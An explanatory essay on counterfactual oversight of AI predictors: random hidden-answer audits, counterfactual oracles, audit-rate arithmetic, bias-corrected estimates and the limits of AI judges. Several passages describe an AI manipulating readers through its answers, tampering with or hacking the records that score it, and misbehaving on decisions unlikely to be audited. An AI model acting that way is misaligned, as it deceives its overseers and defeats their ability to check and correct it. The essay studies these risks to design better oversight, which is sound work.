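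Christiano thinks the full scheme is overkill for most purposes, and would be surprised if researchers ever needed a cryptographically secure random number generator to choose cases. He argues that a very robust method exists that requires fairly few resources, so anyone who uses a method that requires fewer can ask what they are giving up.

In a 2019 post, *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, the researcher Wei Dai restates the idea as four requirements. Developers must train the model on labels, not on rewards for the effects of its answers. People must produce the labels without influence from the model's output. Training must never stop, so that the model can adjust when the cases change. The system must pick the training cases at random.

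The people who label the audited cases can therefore see everything the model saw, but they must not see its answer. If they did, the answer would anchor their verdicts, and training would also reward the model for answers that people are easily persuaded to accept.

### Predictions that make themselves true

A prediction is self-confirming if it comes true once people know about it. *Predicting perverse donors* uses the extreme example of a donor who always gives £1 more than the public prediction, up to a maximum of £2 million. The only accurate public prediction is £2 million, even if the donor would have given very little without a prediction.

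Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, wanted to stop a powerful AI system from exploiting this. Their "Oracle" can do nothing except answer questions, but a clever enough answer might manipulate its readers. In their design, a rare random event, called an erasure, hides the answer from everyone. An automated system stores the answer, waits for the real outcome and scores it. At all other times the Oracle's reward is zero, and people read the answer only after the system has shut the Oracle down. The reward is

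*R* = *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*)

where *I* is 1 if there was an erasure and 0 otherwise, *F* is the real outcome, *o* is the Oracle's answer, and *S* is a scoring rule that gives the highest average score for reporting the expected outcome. Only answers that nobody reads can earn anything, so the best strategy is to predict what will happen if nobody reads the answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) makes the same argument with a diagram: once the outcome that readers might influence no longer affects the reward, the system has no incentive to influence it.

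Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. If nobody saw the prediction, a company made a fixed profit between 0 and 25. If the prediction was public, the company made 70% of that fixed profit plus 60% of the prediction. A company with a fixed profit of 6 made 7.8 when the Oracle publicly predicted 6. A public prediction of 10.5 would have been exactly right, and an Oracle trained on public predictions could have learned to give it. The network was trained only on erasures, when nobody saw its prediction. It learned the fixed profits almost perfectly, but its public predictions stayed wrong.

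Predicting as if nobody will read the answer works better for verdicts than for share prices. A school wants to know what mark an examiner would give without seeing the model's mark. An investor, however, would be unhappy with a forecast of 6 for a company that goes on to make 7.8.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which the erasures happen only inside the system's model of the world. Christiano similarly suggests that a strong predictor could work out what Bob would say if he had been trained as an overseer, without anyone training him. Either method would save human time, but an institution that relied on it entirely would have no human verdicts to check the predictions against.

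### How many audits it takes to catch a rare error

Suppose a model makes a certain serious error in a share *r* of cases, and auditors always recognise it. The chance that *n* random audits all miss it is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of catching at least one instance, the institution needs

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *r*) ≈ 3/*r*

For an error that occurs once in 10,000 cases (*r* = 1/10,000), that is about 30,000 audits. If the institution audits a share *q* of its decisions, it will have made about 3/(*rq*) decisions by then, and about 3/*q* of them will contain the error.

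| Share of decisions audited | Decisions made by then | Errors of this kind by then |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 3 billion | 300,000 |
| 0.1% | 30 million | 3,000 |
| 1% | 3 million | 300 |
| 10% | 300,000 | 30 |
| 25% | 120,000 | 12 |

The figures in the last column don't depend on how rare the error is, because a rarer error takes longer to find but the model also makes it less often. At Christiano's illustrative rate, 300,000 people might receive the same wrong verdict before the institution had a 95% chance of seeing one. Even if it audited a random quarter of its cases, about the share that people score in Texas, 12 people might receive the wrong verdict first.

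A chatbot company might make 3 billion decisions in a short time. A court system with 100,000 custody cases a year would audit only one a year at this rate, and would take 30,000 years to complete 30,000 audits. A very low rate therefore makes sense only for systems that make very many small decisions.

Auditors may also look at an error without noticing that it is serious. If the model and the examiners differ on 5% of essays for ordinary reasons, 30,000 audits will produce about 1,500 disagreements. Only about three of these will be the serious error, and someone has to read all 1,500 to find them.

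Christiano writes that if the model behaves well on its training data, "it really must behave well on test data." This is true of its average behaviour, but not of errors too rare to appear in the sample. Common errors take far fewer audits to detect than rare ones. To measure a disagreement rate of about 10% to within two percentage points, a school needs about 860 audits, whether it has 10,000 essays or 10 million.

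An institution can use its audits more efficiently by checking some groups of cases more often than others. A school might audit one in ten fails and one in a hundred passes, choosing at random within each group. To estimate the overall error rate, it would count each audited fail as ten cases and each audited pass as a hundred. *How to deal with machine learning bias in economic history* (2026) stresses that such corrections work only if the sample follows a known design, so the estimate would be unreliable if staff quietly added cases that looked interesting. Because the school audits passes less often, it would also be slower to notice any fault that turns deserved fails into passes.

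*Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) analyses a related scheme for risk scores, in which a "holdout" group gets no score so that developers can see what happens without the score's influence. The size of the group grows with the square root of the number of cases, so going from 10,000 cases to a million makes it only ten times larger. In the paper's model, the total cost then grows more slowly than the number of cases, which isn't possible if developers never update the score or if they retrain it on data it has influenced. A large institution can therefore use a smaller share of human verdicts than a small one, but it still needs more of them in total.

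### Harm that an audit can't undo

The system acts before the human verdict arrives, so an audit can prevent later errors like the one it finds, but not that error itself. That is acceptable for a mark that the school can correct the following week, but not for an operation on the wrong patient or an AI agent deleting the only copy of a company's records.

The institution could make the system wait for a real person before it does anything irreversible. This would bring back the delay and expense that counterfactual oversight was meant to avoid, but only for those decisions. The institution would also have to recognise them in advance. It can list obvious ones, such as amputations, but some decisions turn out to be irreversible in ways nobody foresaw.

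New kinds of case add to the danger. Wei Dai warns that a model built with current methods might perform very badly while it adjusts to a change. If a school rewrites its marking scheme and audits one essay in 100,000, the model may mark thousands of essays under the old scheme before it sees one marked under the new scheme. The school could temporarily audit far more essays after any change it knows about.

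### Other predictors that influence the human

Hiding the model's answer doesn't help if another model gives the human a similar one. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that after one Oracle (a question-answering AI) has had its answer hidden, nobody should put the same question to a second. If the first Oracle can predict that this will happen, it does best by predicting what will follow once people have read the second one's answer. The two Oracles' predictions could then make each other come true, even though each Oracle learns only from cases in which its own answer stayed hidden.

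A commenter on Wei Dai's post points out that this could happen even if nobody is careless, because other organisations may run their own predictors. Suppose a hospital has one AI tool that reads scans and another that summarises the patient's record and suggests a diagnosis, and each hides its output in a random 1% of cases. A radiologist works without either tool in only 0.01% of cases if the two draws are independent, compared with 1% if both tools use the same draw.

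A hospital can arrange this for tools it controls, but not for a chatbot that a doctor consults at home. It can still ask auditors to record what help they had.

### A model that learned something else

Random audits show how a model behaves, but two models can behave identically for different reasons. One might try to match the human verdict, while another might try to minimize the recorded error, even by changing the records if it got the chance. Both would give the same answers whenever tampering was impossible, so audits of those cases couldn't distinguish them.

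Wei Dai originally wrote that tampering couldn't happen if a secure program simply measured the distance between the answer and the label. Alex Turner objected that this program runs on a physical machine, which a capable enough system might hack. Dai later changed his mind and concluded that developers would need "a rather unnatural kind of agent", one that tries to match the label while ignoring any influence it could have on the label.

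The commenters disagreed about how likely training is to produce the wrong kind of model. One argued that most current algorithms improve performance on each case separately, with no reward for influencing later ones. Another replied that a model with longer-term aims might be easier for training to find. Audits alone can't settle this, and Dai thought developers might have to examine a model's internal workings.

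This worry hardly applies to a program that only outputs essay marks. It is more serious for AI agents with access to the computers that store the labels. Selecting cases for audit after the model has answered gives some protection, because an agent can't save its bad behaviour for cases it knows won't be audited. But if it needs to misbehave only once, an audit rate of 0.001% leaves a 99.999% chance that nobody will check that decision.

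### When the overseers can no longer judge

Counterfactual oversight also needs capable people for as long as the system runs. Arbital's *Synthesizing training data* contains Christiano's reply for overseers who can judge well today but may not be able to later, perhaps because AI systems have changed their surroundings. He imagines that people label cases every morning and the system then works alone for the rest of the day. The afternoon's cases may look different from any that people labelled, so he adds three models to the one that acts:

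- The **distinguisher** estimates whether a case comes from training or from real use. If it is more than 99% sure that the case is real, the system stops and warns the user.
- The **synthesizer** invents cases that the distinguisher can't tell from the coming day's real ones. People label these in the morning.
- The **censor** hides details that would give a real case away, but as few as possible.

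With only the distinguisher, the system would reject any case that showed today's date, because no earlier training case could have shown it. The censor removes details that nobody can forge in advance. In Christiano's example, the pope publishes a digitally signed message each morning. The synthesizer might produce a plausible message but not the signature, so the censor removes the signature from the real message.

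Christiano calls the scheme "not very good" and offers it only as a sign that the problem isn't impossible in principle. Part of the scheme has become easier, since language models can now write convincing exam essays on request. But the synthesizer would also have to anticipate things that haven't happened yet, such as a new way of cheating, which is where human verdicts would be most useful.

Invented cases can find rare errors sooner than random audits. Christiano suggests rewarding the synthesizer for producing realistic cases that the model gets wrong. A school that suspects its model of giving passing marks to fluent nonsense could have 100 such essays written and marked in a week, without waiting for 30,000 random audits. This would show whether the model has the weakness, but not how often students exploit it. It would also find only weaknesses that a person or a model had thought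 to look for.

Random audits don't help if the overseers can't judge the work, because the picture in front of the SmartVault's camera would fool them in an audit too.

### Correcting the model's average with a few human labels

Often an institution wants an overall figure, such as the share of essays that its examiners would pass. It could use only the audited essays, which gives a fair but imprecise answer, or all the model's verdicts, which give a precise but possibly wrong one. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine the two. For an average, their estimate is

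average of *f* over the *N* unaudited cases − average of (*f* − *h*) over the *n* audited cases

The second average measures the model's bias, and subtracting it removes that bias. The 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus

1.96 × √(variance of (*f* − *h*)/*n* + variance of *f*/*N*)

Suppose a model passes 70% of 100,000 essays. Examiners mark another 1,000, chosen at random, without seeing the model's verdicts. They fail 80 that the model passed and pass 20 that it failed. The model's pass rate is therefore 6 percentage points too high, and the corrected estimate is 64%.

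| Method | Estimated pass rate | 95% margin, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Model's verdicts only | 70% | 0.3 |
| Examiners' 1,000 verdicts only | 64% | 3.0 |
| Both combined | 64% | 1.9 |

The model's verdicts alone give the narrowest margin of error, but it is centered on the wrong number. With the combined method, the 1,000 human verdicts give an estimate as precise as about 2,300 would without the model. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the variance of *f* − *h* for yes-or-no verdicts as the share of disagreements minus the square of the bias, which here is 0.10 − 0.06², or about 0.096. A model that disagreed with the examiners more often would therefore save fewer human verdicts.

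The method assumes nothing about how the model works, but it needs a random sample from the same population and a model not trained on the audited labels. A school that retrains on its audits should estimate the bias with a separate set of labels. *How to deal with machine learning bias in economic history* also relays a warning against using fewer than 200 labels when the data have a complex structure. Most versions assume that the institution fixes its sampling plan in advance, although *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes extensions that let it choose later cases based on earlier labels.

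If the model is poor enough, using it can widen the interval. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) therefore gives the model's verdicts a weight calculated from the data. A weight of 0 ignores the model, and a weight of 1 gives the original formula. In the essay example, the best weight is about 0.8, which narrows the margin only slightly.

An accurate average doesn't correct any individual verdict. After the calculation, the school knows the model passes too many essays, but the students it wrongly passed or failed keep their results.

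### Can a second AI do most of the auditing?

To save more human time, an institution could have another AI model check the predictor and use a few human verdicts to correct the checker's bias. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that if the checker is no more accurate than the predictor, this method can at best halve the number of human verdicts needed, however many cases the checker reviews.

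The limit depends on the correlation *ρ* between the AI judge's scores and the true scores, which here record whether the predictor matched the human verdict. Each human label used together with the judge is worth at most

1/(1 − *ρ*²)

labels used alone. Dorner and colleagues prove that *ρ*² can't exceed ½ when the judge is no more accurate than the graded model, which gives the factor of two.

Suppose a predictor matches the human verdict in 900 of 1,000 cases. The AI judge flags all 100 mismatches, but also flags 100 of the matches. It is right about 900 cases, though half of its flags are false alarms. Here *ρ*² is 0.44, and each human label is worth 1.8 labels used without the judge. A judge that approved everything would also be right about 900 cases, but it would save no labels. A high agreement rate is therefore weak evidence of how useful an AI judge will be.

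The proof requires yes-or-no scores, human labels from a uniform random sample, and an estimate that is right on average. The judge must also agree with the true scores at least half the time, but no more often than the graded model is right. The limit is higher if the judge makes fewer mistakes than the graded model. If it makes a tenth as many, a related result for judges that can give probabilities raises the limit from 2 to 20. An AI judge can save much more human work when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or when the graded model is much weaker than the judge.

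In experiments on a multiple-choice test and on chatbot comparisons, the best possible saving with yes-or-no scores was below a factor of two, and often well below, except when leading models judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. These models date from 2024 or earlier, but the theorem also applies to newer ones.

*Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) found even less benefit when it compared AI judges' scores with workers' ratings. After calibration, the best judge's scores explained only 8.5% of the variation in individual ratings. By the formula above, a correlation that weak could make each human label count as at most about 1.09 labels. In practice, adding the judges' predictions didn't consistently make the estimates more precise, and the confidence intervals were wider at every number of human labels tested.

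Skipping the human correction is risky when an institution compares several models. Suppose each candidate correctly decides every yes-or-no case that the AI judge does, plus some that the judge gets wrong. Those extra correct answers disagree with the judge and count as mistakes, so the best candidate ranks last. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a correction measured on one model may not hold equally well for another, so applying one may not fix the ranking. A school that replaces its marking model but keeps using the old bias estimate faces the same problem.

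### Reference sets that people keep renewing

A system that Meta described in September 2026 combines several of these ideas. Luo and Gao (2026), in *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents*, explain how the company checks AI agents that answer customers on behalf of businesses. For each sampled conversation:

1. An AI judge and a human reviewer label the conversation independently.
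2. If they agree, their answer becomes the final label.
3. If they disagree, a stronger reviewer sees both labels and the judge's reasoning, then decides.
4. Top annotators audit a sample of these decisions, and a smaller group of experts can overrule them.

Only the initial reviewer's verdict is a fresh human label, because the judge's argument may influence the stronger reviewer's verdict. The second step also doesn't catch mistakes that the judge and the initial reviewer share.

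The settled cases go into reference sets, which Meta uses to test reviewers and new versions of the judge. It keeps renewing most of these sets because the guidelines, products and customers' questions change. A separate set stays fixed so that developers can tell whether a new judge does worse on cases the old one handled well. Managers also mix reference cases into reviewers' ordinary work without telling them.

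Luo and Gao measure accuracy by the net detection rate, which is the share of real problems that a judge flags minus the share of sound conversations that it flags by mistake. A perfect judge scores 1, and one that flags at random scores 0. The score is also the fraction of a real change in the rate of problems that the judge will report. If a judge scores 0.55 and the true rate rises by 10 percentage points, the reported rate will rise by only 5.5 points.

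Meta's judge had been in use for more than a year when the company first audited it in this way. Each part had looked acceptable by itself. But the judge's net detection rate for conversations in which the agent could have helped and didn't was −0.022, no better than chance. Over three more audits, that rate rose to 0.22, 0.33 and then 0.550, compared with 0.611 for the human group. At detecting whether the business had failed to supply the necessary information, the judge improved from 0.299 to 0.686, above the human group's 0.553.

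People and the judge together did better than either alone. For one agent, the combined process correctly determined whether the customer's task was complete in 82.1% of conversations, compared with 75.6% for the judge and 67.9% for people. Luo and Gao report no confidence intervals for these comparisons. Their study also had no control group, and Meta was changing the guidelines, the judge and the reviewers' training at the same time, so it doesn't show which change helped.

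The scores then stopped improving and were flat or slightly down for ten more weeks. After that, the reviewers' labels always matched the audit labels. Luo and Gao treat the reviewers' accuracy from then on as unmeasurable rather than perfect. The labels would also match if the auditors had begun to accept whatever label was already there.
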